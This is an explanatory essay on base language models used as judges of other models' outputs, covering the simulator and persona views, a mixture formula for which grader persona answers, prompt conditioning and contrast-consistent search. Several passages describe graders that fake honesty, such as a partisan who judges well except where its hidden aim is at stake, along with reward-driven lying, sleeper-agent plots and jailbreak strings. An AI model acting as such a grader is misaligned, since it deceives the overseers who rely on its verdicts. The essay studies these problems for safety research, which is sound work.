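# Which persona answers when a base model is prompted to evaluate another model

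## Base models as judges and the simulator view

A base model is a language model that has been through pretraining and no later training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus of books, news articles, code and forum threads. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude have also gone through post-training, in which developers turn a base model into an assistant using demonstrations of good answers, human preference ratings, or reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

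Researchers often use one language model to grade another's output, since human graders are slow and cannot always tell whether an answer is right. Most of these judges are post-trained assistants. A base model can also judge, but it has not been trained to follow requests. It continues text, so it produces a verdict only if one is a likely continuation of the prompt.

Predicting text is better preparation for grading than it sounds, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic. If a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, predicting the rest well requires understanding multiplication. Predicting what people will do or say likewise requires understanding them. In an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda wants a job reference from an ex-colleague, David, who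 is secretly after the same job. Continuing the story well requires keeping track of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to imitate in this way personas.

### Reading a verdict from a prompt

An evaluation prompt is text that presents another model's output and leaves a place for a verdict. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a very plain one with the base versions of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. It gives a question and a claimed answer, then breaks off in the middle of a sentence. Suppose another model has multiplied 347 by 28 and got 9,616 (the right answer is 9,716). In this format the prompt would be:

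> Question: What is 347 × 28?
>
> Claim: 347 × 28 = 9,616.
>
> I think this Claim is

One way to get a verdict is to let the model generate text and search it for "True" or "False". An assistant will usually produce one of these words, but a base model may instead continue with any other plausible text, such as a remark about the question or the next item on a worksheet.

The other way is to generate nothing and read the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the calculation for a prompt that ends just before a Yes or a No:

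$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

A margin above zero counts as Yes and a margin below zero as No. The logistic function, σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), converts the margin Δ into a score between 0 and 1, equal to P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). The multiplication prompt uses True and False instead of Yes and No. If the model gives True a probability of 0.2 and False 0.6, the margin is about −1.1, the score is 0.25, and the verdict is False.

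The score carries more information than the Yes or No alone. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the sampled answer as a "one-bit degradation" of the underlying probability. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become Yes after thresholding. The paper also sums the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict, so that the result does not depend on one spelling.

However, the margin doesn't show how likely the model was to give a verdict at all, which matters more for base models than for assistants. If True had a probability of 0.002 and False 0.006, the score would still be 0.25, although the model would almost certainly have written something other than a verdict. Anyone who scores a base model this way should therefore check the total probability of the two answers as well as their ratio.

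Some commercial models do not permit the second reading. The benchmark paper *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) had to exclude several of OpenAI's post-trained models as judges for this reason. The gpt-5 models returned no log-probabilities for its requests, and gpt-6-astra rejected the requests. A researcher who runs an open-weight base model on their own hardware avoids this problem.

### Why anyone would want a base model as judge

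The main attraction of using a base model as a judge is that it has not been post-trained. Post-training rewards a model for output that raters or scoring systems approve of, even though they can approve of false statements. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) warns that if a human evaluator would disapprove of a model's bad behaviour, the model may learn to lie about it because lying earns more reward. A post-trained judge might tell its users what they like to hear. It might also have picked up goals of its own, which would be a serious defect in a judge meant to catch bad goals in other models.

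Pretraining does not reward a model for influencing a reader or pleasing a rater. The next token in the document is the same whatever the model predicts, and no rater judges the prediction.

The second attraction is that a base model may already have the knowledge needed for judging. Wen and colleagues state that pretrained models have learned rich representations of mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, and that the task is to elicit these concepts (get the model to use them) rather than to teach them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) provides some earlier evidence for this. In it, researchers at Anthropic had models propose answers to questions and then give the probability, called P(True), that a proposed answer was correct. They mainly studied models trained to imitate human writing. When questions were in the right format, larger models were well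 calibrated on true/false and multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers to which they gave 80 percent probability were right about 80 percent of the time.

When Wen and colleagues prompted Llama 3 base models to judge mathematical solutions, common misconceptions and the helpfulness of responses, accuracy was often no better than guessing, even with a prompt that Anthropic had carefully optimised to make pretrained models behave like assistants. They then had the same models search for a set of labels that were logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. For the mathematics and the misconceptions, training on those labels worked as well as training on the correct ones. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge, but direct prompting had not elicited it.

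*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns about methods that don't use human labels. A dataset may contain features that the model picks up more readily than truthfulness, and humans may be unable to detect them. A base model could then sort answers very consistently by, for example, how confident they sound.

### A precedent in Constitutional AI

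Researchers have already used base models as judges. The best-known example is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. The assistant produced two responses to each of a large number of prompts, many written to provoke harmful behaviour. A separate "feedback model", typically a pretrained one, then chose between the two.

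The evaluation prompt was a multiple-choice question, preceded by several worked examples in the same format. It showed the conversation, stated a principle for choosing, listed the responses as options (A) and (B), and ended with "The answer is:". Bai and colleagues read the log-probabilities of the two options and used the normalised values as targets to train a preference model, which then scored responses to provide the reward for training the assistant. Keeping the probabilities gave much better results than rounding them to 0 or 1, which gives some practical support to the second way of reading a verdict.

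The feedback model labelled 182,831 pairs of responses for harmlessness, and human raters found the assistants trained on these labels significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback. So a base model's verdicts can be good enough, on average, to train on.

The precedent is only partial, because Bai and colleagues used a base model as the judge only where the judgement took a single token. When they wanted the judge to reason step by step before answering, they switched to a model trained with reinforcement learning for helpfulness, because it wrote better reasoning. An earlier stage of the method, in which a model criticised and revised its own responses, also used a post-trained model.

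Wen and colleagues later used their search method to have the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of outputs. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, that assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

The feedback model in Constitutional AI used 16 principles, one of which was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. That person is the standard for comparing the two responses, but the prompt does not specify who applies that standard and answers (A) or (B).

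### The simulator view

The simulator view holds that some persona always answers a prompt, at least in the sense that the text has an implied writer. The pseudonymous researcher janus gave the view its best-known statement in 2022, after hundreds of hours with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, writers on AI safety had mostly discussed agents, which pursue a goal, and oracles, which try to answer questions truthfully. Janus argued that a text predictor is neither, although it can produce the text that either would write.

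The simulator view rests on a distinction between a rule and what it produces. The trained model is the rule, or "simulator". Given some text, it yields probabilities for the next token; a program picks a token, adds it to the text and applies the rule again. The characters who appear in the text are "simulacra", or personas in the newer vocabulary. They can have beliefs and aims, argue with each other in the same scene, and vanish when the scene changes, while the rule stays the same.

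In janus's analogy, a base model is like the laws of physics, and the test-taker it simulates is like a student sitting an exam. The laws govern every movement of the student's pen, but a failing grade reflects what that student knows, and another student under the same laws may pass. Similarly, a base model's wrong answer under one prompt is evidence about the test-taker that prompt produced, but poor evidence about how the same model could answer under a different prompt.

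It also follows that a base model has no general tendency to tell the truth. Its training favours realistic continuations, and people often write things that are wrong, so a model that predicted only true statements would do badly on much of the internet. janus mentions a user who got the correct answer from a model after asking it to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself. This anecdote illustrates what the view predicts, but it is not an experiment.

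According to janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, an older claim in AI safety that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If such agents are also predictable in principle, a sufficiently good predictor can imitate any of them. The limit on skill is only an upper one, so a model that is strong at chess can still imitate a weak player.

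The thesis assumes that training has produced a system that only predicts, so it does not rule out aims in the predictor itself. It describes what a model can imitate, not how often a given kind of character will appear. When applied to judging, the thesis implies that a model that can produce an expert's verdict can also produce the verdict of a careless grader, a flatterer, or somebody who wants one side to win.

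Critics have objected that "simulation" is the wrong picture of how these models work internally. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. The writer started with the primes and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. Factoring is far harder, and imitating the writer's thoughts would not help. Defenders reply that the view was never about internal workings. In their account, the simulated "world" is the text, and the model is the rule that continues it. The objection seems right about the internal workings, but it does not refute this narrower claim, and the problem about judges depends only on the narrower claim.

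Marks and colleagues, who credit janus and several others with the simulator view, extend it to today's assistants. They argue that post-training refines the traits of one persona, the Assistant, and that users of the finished product mostly interact with that persona. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the idea, a model's performance as the Assistant before post-training is "pure roleplay".

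Post-training may teach a model to please its raters, but it also gives the model a default character that developers can study and correct. A researcher who chooses a base model as a judge to avoid rater-pleasing also gives up that default character.

### Whose verdict it is

The case for using a base model as a judge rests largely on its training history. But the model's verdict is a prediction of what some character would say, and a clean training history is at most a reason to trust the model as a predictor, not to trust the character's judgment.

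The multiplication prompt does not specify who says "I think". The speaker could be a teacher marking homework, a classmate who made the same mistake, or a forum user who did not check. Even if the model internally computes 9,716, the most likely next word could still be "True" if the text resembles pages where people get arithmetic wrong. The log-probabilities do not remove this ambiguity. A score of 0.25 may reflect uncertainty about the answer, or the model may have computed the answer correctly and the score may reflect uncertainty about who is marking it.

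Good average results don't rule out a hidden aim in the grader. The labels in *Constitutional AI* were useful over many thousands of comparisons, and Bai and colleagues found the probabilities reasonably well calibrated on questions with known answers. But a grader with its own aim could do equally well on such questions and misjudge only the few outputs that affect that aim.

What in an evaluation prompt determines which character answers? Can a researcher word the prompt so that the character is both competent and honest? Could the character have aims not stated in the prompt? Would it still be the same character after a hundred verdicts?

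## How an evaluation prompt selects the character that answers

When an evaluation prompt doesn't specify who is answering, a base model still has to predict the verdict. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that the model keeps a range of characters that fit the text so far, some more probable than others, and refines that range as the text goes on, rather than choosing one character and then playing it. The paper compares this to improvised theatre, as opposed to a scripted play whose actors have studied their parts.

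Shanahan and colleagues compare the role a language model plays to the secret object in a game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes/no questions. A person would choose the object at the start, but a language model does not commit to one unless it writes the choice down, so each of its answers only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. This is a thought experiment in which ChatGPT, a post-trained assistant, answers the questions, and Shanahan and colleagues give no counts of how often the object changes. When the role is that of a grader, the text may likewise fit several graders, and the model need not have settled on any of them.

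Post-training does not entirely remove the ambiguity about which character answers. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) says that a model may have a default character, something like a helpful assistant, but describes the model as maintaining a distribution over possible characters at every point in a conversation.

### The mixture formula

If x is the evaluation prompt, v is a verdict and p is a persona, the probability of the verdict is

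$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_{p} P(p \mid x)\, P(v \mid p, x)$$

*PICLe* (2024), a paper about getting language models to take on chosen personas, uses the same decomposition with an integral instead of the sum.

The left-hand side is what a researcher can measure, such as the probability that the model gives to "True" after the prompt.

The weight of a persona, P(p | x), is the probability that persona p is about to give the verdict, given the whole prompt x. The weights of all the characters that the model can imitate add up to 1, but Shanahan and colleagues note that only a tiny subset has a probability significantly above zero at any one time.

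P(v | p, x) is the probability that persona p gives verdict v on this particular answer. It depends on the persona's knowledge, standards and aims. A classmate who made the same mistake is likely to write "True", and so is an expert who recognizes the mistake but wants the answer to pass.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

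$$P(p \mid x) \propto P(p)\, P(x \mid p)$$

P(p) is the persona's weight before the model has read any prompt, and it depends largely on how common writers like this persona are in the training data. P(x | p) is the probability that a text involving this persona contains the prompt's words. A persona therefore gains weight when the prompt is more typical of its texts than of other personas' texts.

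For two competing personas, A and B, it is easier to work with odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}$$

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, derive an equivalent expression for any model whose predictions are a mixture of two components. They focus mainly on post-trained models but state that the framework also applies to pretrained ones. Suppose careless graders outnumber careful ones nine to one, and a prompt is 20 times as likely to appear in a careful grader's text as in a careless one's. The prompt raises the odds of a careful grader from 1:9 to 20:9, which is a weight of about 0.69.

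The effect grows quickly with prompt length because the ratios for successive sentences multiply. If each sentence is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely under one persona as under the rest, seven sentences multiply that persona's odds by about 1,100, enough to bring a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 to roughly even odds. A prompt can therefore bring out a rare kind of grader if its sentences are more typical of that grader. With a short, neutral prompt like the one in the multiplication example, the persona that answers depends much more on the prior.

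Here x is the whole prompt, including the answer under evaluation, and a base model reads it all as a single text. If the answer is full of slang and misspellings, some settings become more likely than others, and so do the people who would normally comment there. Under the formula, two answers with the same mistake can therefore get different verdicts just because their style suggests different graders.

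### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has given a flawed answer, and the evaluation prompt fits three personas: a careful grader, an agreeable reviewer who dislikes giving bad marks, and a partisan who wants the judged model to do well.

| Persona | Weight | Chance of passing the answer | Weight × chance | Weight after a pass | Weight after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
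| Careful grader | 0.6 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Agreeable reviewer | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Partisan | 0.1 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0 |

The fourth column sums to 0.43, so a researcher who samples one verdict has a 43% chance of getting a pass. One who reads the log-probabilities instead gets a margin of log(0.43/0.57), or about −0.28, and records a fail.

The score of 0.43 is in the middle because the model's probability is spread across the three personas, not because any of them finds the case difficult. The careful grader is fairly sure that the answer should fail, and the other two are nearly certain to pass it.

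Now suppose the model's first verdict is a pass, and it stays in the text. The pass is evidence about the grader, so the weights change. The careful grader's weight becomes 0.06/0.43, or about 0.14, the agreeable reviewer's rises to 0.63, and the partisan's rises to 0.23. If the next answer is equally flawed, its chance of a pass is now about 81%. If the first verdict had been a fail, that chance would be about 14%. The kind of grader that judges the second answer therefore depends largely on a first verdict that could easily have gone either way.

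This happens only when the earlier verdict stays in the prompt. If the researcher puts each answer into a fresh copy of the prompt, the weights start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 every time.

The partisan's weight falls to zero after one fail only because the example assumes he passes every answer. A partisan who failed some answers to look fair would keep part of his weight, and if he failed them as often as the careful grader does, the verdicts would not be evidence for either one over the other.

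### Conditioning on text, not on facts

Writing "The grader is honest and careful" at the top of the prompt raises the careful grader's weight less than it appears to, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text: somebody writes something, it reaches the internet, and a developer collects and filters it. The model receives only the output of this process and has to infer the rest.

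Hubinger and colleagues use an example from earlier work, in which a predictor watches a diamond in a vault through a camera. An operator can condition the predictor on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there, because a thief may have put a picture in front of the lens. They call a condition on what the camera shows an *observation conditional*. Every prompt is of this kind. A developer who prompts a base model with "The grader is honest" conditions it on a document containing those words, not on the grader being honest.

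The model then infers the circumstances in which somebody would have written the sentence. It might come from an examination board's guidance, an advertisement for a grading service, or a novel that later exposes the grader. The sentence's effect depends on how common each of these cases is and how good the verdicts in each tend to be.

The character that answers also depends on what else the model has learned. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, a text reports that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one that had learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. Similarly, the same line about an honest grader may help with one base model but not another.

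Developers could help by tagging every training document with its date and web address, so that a researcher could prompt with the tag of a reliable site. Hubinger and colleagues favour this for some purposes, but note that a tag is still an observation, and that somebody could have faked or mislabelled it.

Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. Given the same heading presented as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation in the field, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. Text-davinci-003 had been through post-training. Under the same settings, the base model davinci mostly produced repetition and memorised text, but it also seemed not to treat the plain heading as the title of a real solution.

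The changed heading evidently changed the kind of document the model predicted, but Hubinger and colleagues could not tell whether the second text was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a prediction of what a document making such a claim would contain. A researcher who heads an evaluation prompt "Report of the independent review panel" cannot tell either. The verdict may come with more thorough-looking reasons, which is some evidence that the persona has changed, but the verdict may be no better.

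Another of their tests is closer to grading. They asked text-davinci-002, also a post-trained model, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when the article contained no obvious clue to its real date. They tentatively interpreted this as a sign that the model treats text about the future as fiction. But the pattern was irregular. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York dated July. So a detail outside the judged text can change the verdict, but these results are weak evidence that the change comes from a sensible inference about the source.

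### Praise that lowers accuracy

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 essay by Cleo Nardo on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to prompts that praise the character who answers. A text predictor will repeat popular errors, such as the belief that red angers bulls, so prompt writers often describe this character. In Nardo's example, Bob asks Alice for the capital of France, and the prompt describes Alice as a smart, honest assistant with instant access to an online encyclopaedia. This normally produces better answers than the question alone, because characters described this way are more often correct in internet text.

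Praising a character more does not always make its answers more accurate. Nardo's second character, Jane, has an IQ of 9000, unlimited computing power, perfect honesty and unlimited benevolence. Nobody describes a real person like this, so the text is more likely to be fiction, perhaps bad fiction, where characters described as brilliant make stupid mistakes to advance the plot. Nardo concludes that Jane will answer less accurately than Alice.

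The mixture formula shows how this could happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "brilliant" characters answer some kind of question correctly 95% of the time in factual writing and 60% of the time in bad fiction. If Alice's description leaves a 20% chance that the text is fiction, her accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If Jane's description raises that chance to 80%, her accuracy is 67%. Jane's accuracy is lower only because the praise in her description gives more weight to the fictional characters, since each type of character is as competent as before.

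Nardo argues that adding a claim that the story about Jane is "100% true and factual" does not repair the prompt, citing a phrase from the philosopher Jacques Derrida usually translated as "there is no outside-text". Readers treat a book's preface or blurb as a reliable description of its contents, so a falsehood there is a lie, while a falsehood in the story itself is merely fiction. A prompt has no such preface. The model receives the sentence vouching for the story as more of the same text, so if Jane is unbelievable, that sentence becomes unbelievable too. The same applies in an evaluation prompt to "This grader has no conflicts of interest" and to any further sentence that guarantees it.

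Nardo gives no measurements, so the claim about Jane is a prediction. It is also about text predictors. A post-trained assistant may respond to praise differently, because its developers have rewarded it for taking instructions at face value.

Prompts may still help even though a sentence cannot prove its own truth, and Hubinger and colleagues are fairly optimistic on this point. They discuss a prompt titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could belong to a serious book or to an April Fools' joke. They suggest adding observations that would rarely accompany a joke, such as the book still being online on other days, other researchers analysing it in technical detail, and reliable newspapers reporting on it. These observations are also only text, but a joke would seldom come with all of them, so together they can make a serious book much more likely.

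Nardo gives a compatible rule that a prompt should be implausible from any source that would not do the task. "The grader is honest" fails this test because the description can introduce honest graders, flatterers and partisans alike, so the ratio P(x | A)/P(x | B) stays close to 1 and the weights barely change. A prompt could instead show the same grader working through an earlier calculation (347 × 20 = 6,940, 347 × 8 = 2,776, total 9,716). A careless grader would seldom have written that, but a competent partisan might have, on a question where he had no stake. It is therefore easier to write a prompt that selects against incompetence than one that selects against dishonesty.

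### The split into personas is not unique

All of this relies on dividing the model's predictions among personas, which can be done in many ways. Wolf and colleagues point out that any language model's distribution can be written as a mixture, for instance by treating each source of training text as a component. These components can be sorted into two groups in any way, and each group is again a proper distribution. Because the formula fits any language model, its fit is not evidence that the model contains personas.

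The worked example has the same problem. If the agreeable reviewer and the partisan are merged into a single lenient grader with a weight of 0.4 who passes 92.5% of such answers, the chance of a pass is still 43%. It is also 43% if all three characters are replaced with a single erratic grader who passes flawed answers 43% of the time.

Further verdicts rule out some of these descriptions. If the erratic grader decides each case afresh, the chance of a second pass remains 43%, whereas the mixture predicts 81%. But the merged lenient grader also gives 81%, if he becomes very slightly more lenient after each pass to allow for the partisan's growing share. No number of verdicts can distinguish descriptions that assign the same probability to every sequence of verdicts.

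A defender of personas can reply that some ways of dividing the training documents are more useful than others. Grouping documents by how careful the writer is might help predict a verdict, while grouping them by the first letter of their titles would not, even though it also gives a valid mixture. The better divisions are those whose components behave recognisably across many prompts.

Marks and colleagues describe experiments that located an "Assistant Axis" in the internal activity of post-trained models, a direction that tracks how closely the current character resembles a helpful AI assistant. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent similar human characters. This suggests that at least one difference between characters is a real feature of how base models process text and not only a choice made by whoever writes the formula. The experiments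 do not establish that a base model separates careful graders from agreeable or partisan ones, which is the distinction that matters for judging.

### Authors, plots and data files

Describing the model as simulating only a character may also be too narrow. Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a language model, at least a larger one, simulates just one actor at a time, such as the author of a text. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a model that simulated only the author would predict text badly. Hubinger and colleagues expect a capable model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant things roughly.

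What a fictional character says also depends on what its author knows and intends. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may have wanted the character to be right but not known the correct figure, or may have chosen the number for another reason, such as sending readers a coded message. The same explanations could apply to a grader who marks the incorrect equation 347 × 28 = 9,616 as "True".

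Marks and colleagues also mention plots in which a helpful AI assistant becomes corrupted without planning to, or turns out to be an unwitting sleeper agent. Similarly, a story could contain an honest inspector fooled by a forger. In that case, the prompt would have selected an honest grader, but the verdict would still be wrong.

Sometimes the most likely source of the next words is something other than a person, such as a program. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued with a closing quotation mark and several lines of technical metadata, as though the request were an entry in a Python notebook file. Claude Opus 4.6 is post-trained, but in their experience such models continue text outside a conversation much as base models do. An evaluation prompt could likewise look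 like a row in a dataset, with the verdict as the next field. The "grader" would then be whoever or whatever filled in that column, possibly a program. Hubinger and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model treats its input as somebody's prompt and writes more of it.

The simplest reply is to let p stand for a whole situation instead of a person. The situation includes the grader, the author, the setting, the date, and how the text reached the training data. The formula stays the same, but the prompt becomes harder to write because it must both specify an honest and competent grader and suggest a kind of document in which such graders reach correct verdicts and the document reports them accurately.

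### A verdict with no persona behind it

A more radical objection is that the model answers Yes or No without representing anything like a character or a situation. Hubinger and colleagues list a loose collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, as one possibility for what a language model is. They set this possibility aside to study predictive models, without claiming to refute it. Their only constraint is that any version of it must account for mechanisms at least as complex as induction heads, which are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and copy what came next.

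This objection is most plausible for single-token verdicts. A long review can reveal more of a character, whereas a Yes or No may simply reflect which word tends to follow questions of that form. Marks and colleagues report a case of this type from Claude Haiku 4.5, a post-trained model. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked through the sum in its reasoning and concluded that the equation was correct. Its answer then began with "No", called the equation incorrect, and immediately took this back, which people rarely do over a simple sum. Marks and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a strong bias towards "No" on yes/no questions about basic arithmetic.

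Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model was still trying to portray a character but had inconsistent material for it. They suggest it represented the Assistant as knowledgeable but also as someone who answers "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. This is possible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation. If coherent verdicts count as successful portrayals and incoherent ones as failed portrayals, it is hard to say what verdict would count against the persona account. A bias towards one word explains the same episode with fewer assumptions.

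Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make post-trained models comply with harmful requests, even though a reader could infer nothing about anyone's character from them. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings exploit a "bug" in the model and corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant. If so, a prompt can change the output without making a different persona more plausible. A judge could be open to the same kind of attack, because its prompt includes the output it evaluates. A developer who had thought only about personas would have no reason to look for such an attack.

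A researcher can test the two explanations for a verdict against each other by asking "Is this answer correct?" in one prompt and "Does this answer contain an error?" in another. A grader who thinks the answer is flawed should say No to the first and Yes to the second, while a bias towards the word "No" produces No both times. If both replies imply the same verdict, that rules out a bias towards one word, but it doesn't prove that a persona produced the verdict.

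### If personas are only a description

Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents the characters it plays. They offer the idea of characters as a vocabulary for describing, explaining and shaping what models do. If it is only a vocabulary, "the careful grader" and "the partisan" are just names for patterns in the verdicts.

The argument about observation conditionals holds whether the model is a collection of heuristics or a simulator of people, because it only requires that the model predicts text from text. A sentence that praises the grader will improve the verdicts to the extent that better verdicts follow such sentences in text like the training data. Nardo's reasoning about Jane also holds if "characters in bad fiction" is replaced with "text that resembles bad fiction".

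A score of 0.43 can still be an average over very different ways the document might continue, and a researcher cannot tell from it whether the answer is borderline or the prompt is vague. The researcher can investigate this by rewording the prompt while keeping the answer fixed. Large changes in the score would suggest that the prompt is vague.

If "careful grader" is only a name for a pattern in a base model's arithmetic verdicts, it gives us no reason to expect the same pattern in chemistry. We expect a careful person who checks arithmetic thoroughly to check a chemistry calculation thoroughly too, because carefulness is a trait that people keep from one task to the next. Without such a trait to rely on, the researcher would have to test the judge separately on each kind of output. The researcher would also need a separate test for favouritism, since a base model's verdicts could favour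 one system over another without a partisan character behind them.

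## What makes a grader honest, and whose opinion a verdict reports

An honest grader is a persona that reports what the model's own knowledge supports, even when nobody can check. Rejecting 347 × 28 = 9,616 is weak evidence of honesty because anyone with a calculator can check that verdict.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, use a model's "knowledge" as loose shorthand for the real-world information in its weights, the parameters that training adjusts. They leave open whether models believe anything. They care that something in the weights produces consistently successful predictions.

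An honest grader in this sense can still be wrong. If the training data taught the model a wrong melting point, an honest grader will pass an answer that repeats it. If the model's information doesn't settle a question, the honest score is close to 0.5.

### Four graders that resemble an honest one

At least four other kinds of grader can look honest. One is diligent only when somebody can check the result, and otherwise judges the answer by how well it is written. Another predicts what a typical human rater would say. A third, the yes-man, agrees with whoever spoke last. The fourth, the partisan, has an aim, such as getting one company's system approved, and judges well whenever that aim is not at stake or a wrong verdict would be easy to spot.

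The answer in each of the following four cases is wrong, and the model has the knowledge to detect the error, so an honest grader marks all four answers wrong.

| Case | Honest | Diligent if checked | Typical rater | Yes-man | Partisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer repeats the popular belief that red angers bulls. A reference book corrects it. | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The answer is 347 × 28 = 9,616. A colleague adds that he checked it and it is right. | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
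| A well-written proof has an error that no human would find. A colleague says he doubts the proof. | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The partisan's favourite system wrote a proof with a similar error, but the writing is so poor that raters distrust it. A colleague doubts it too. | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Any two of the five graders differ in at least one row, but a researcher can check only the first two cases. The honest grader, the diligent-if-checked grader and the partisan give identical verdicts on those two. More cases of the same kind would not help, because under the mixture formula a verdict that all three would give does not change the odds between them. This is an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit all the data the researcher can collect.

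The last two cases do separate the three graders, but the researcher can score them only if she knows the proofs are wrong. She could plant an error in a proof that looks uncheckable. This would expose the grader who is diligent only when his work can be checked, if the text gave no hint that it was a test. It would expose the partisan only if the planted case happened to bear on his aim, which she doesn't know.

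### Contrast-consistent search

Another approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a text, instead of its verdict. The activations might represent whether a statement is true even when the model is about to write something false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding such a representation without any correct answers to learn from.

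CCS starts from a set of yes/no questions. Each becomes a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations. The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove its effect, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the Yes texts from the activation of each Yes text, and does the same for the No texts. One of the remaining differences should be that one text is true and the other false.

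The researcher then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The probe computes a weighted sum of the normalised activations and converts it into a number p between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Training chooses the weights that minimise this loss, averaged over the questions:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

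The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the second term penalises the probe unless one probability is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0 + 0.01, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0 + 0.25. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8, which would make both answers true, have a loss of 0.49 + 0.64.

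To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and takes anything above 0.5 as a Yes. The loss doesn't determine whether a high probe output means "true" or "false", because a probe that gets every answer backwards can be just as consistent and confident. In the original evaluation, the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' outputs, corrected for bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time. For the base model GPT-J, the figures were 61.7% and 56.0%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 78.1% on GPT-J, so CCS had missed much of the information in the activations.

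In another test relevant to judging, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each prompt to draw out false answers. For UnifiedQA, a model further trained on question answering, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The paper notes that the model behaved similarly when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the prefix may have had this effect just because it was unfamiliar text. The result therefore may not show that the probe can recover what a model knows when false answers have misled its outputs.

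The argument for CCS was that truth satisfies consistency rules that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. If so, a probe that satisfies those rules is probably detecting truth.

### Any yes/no feature can reach optimal loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that for any yes/no feature of the questions, some probe outputs that feature's value and has the lowest possible CCS loss.

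A probe can reach zero loss by detecting only whether a question mentions an animal. If the question mentions one, the probe gives 1 to the Yes text and 0 to the No text, and if it doesn't, the probe gives the reverse. Both terms of the loss are zero because the two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. But this probe answers Yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats minerals?"

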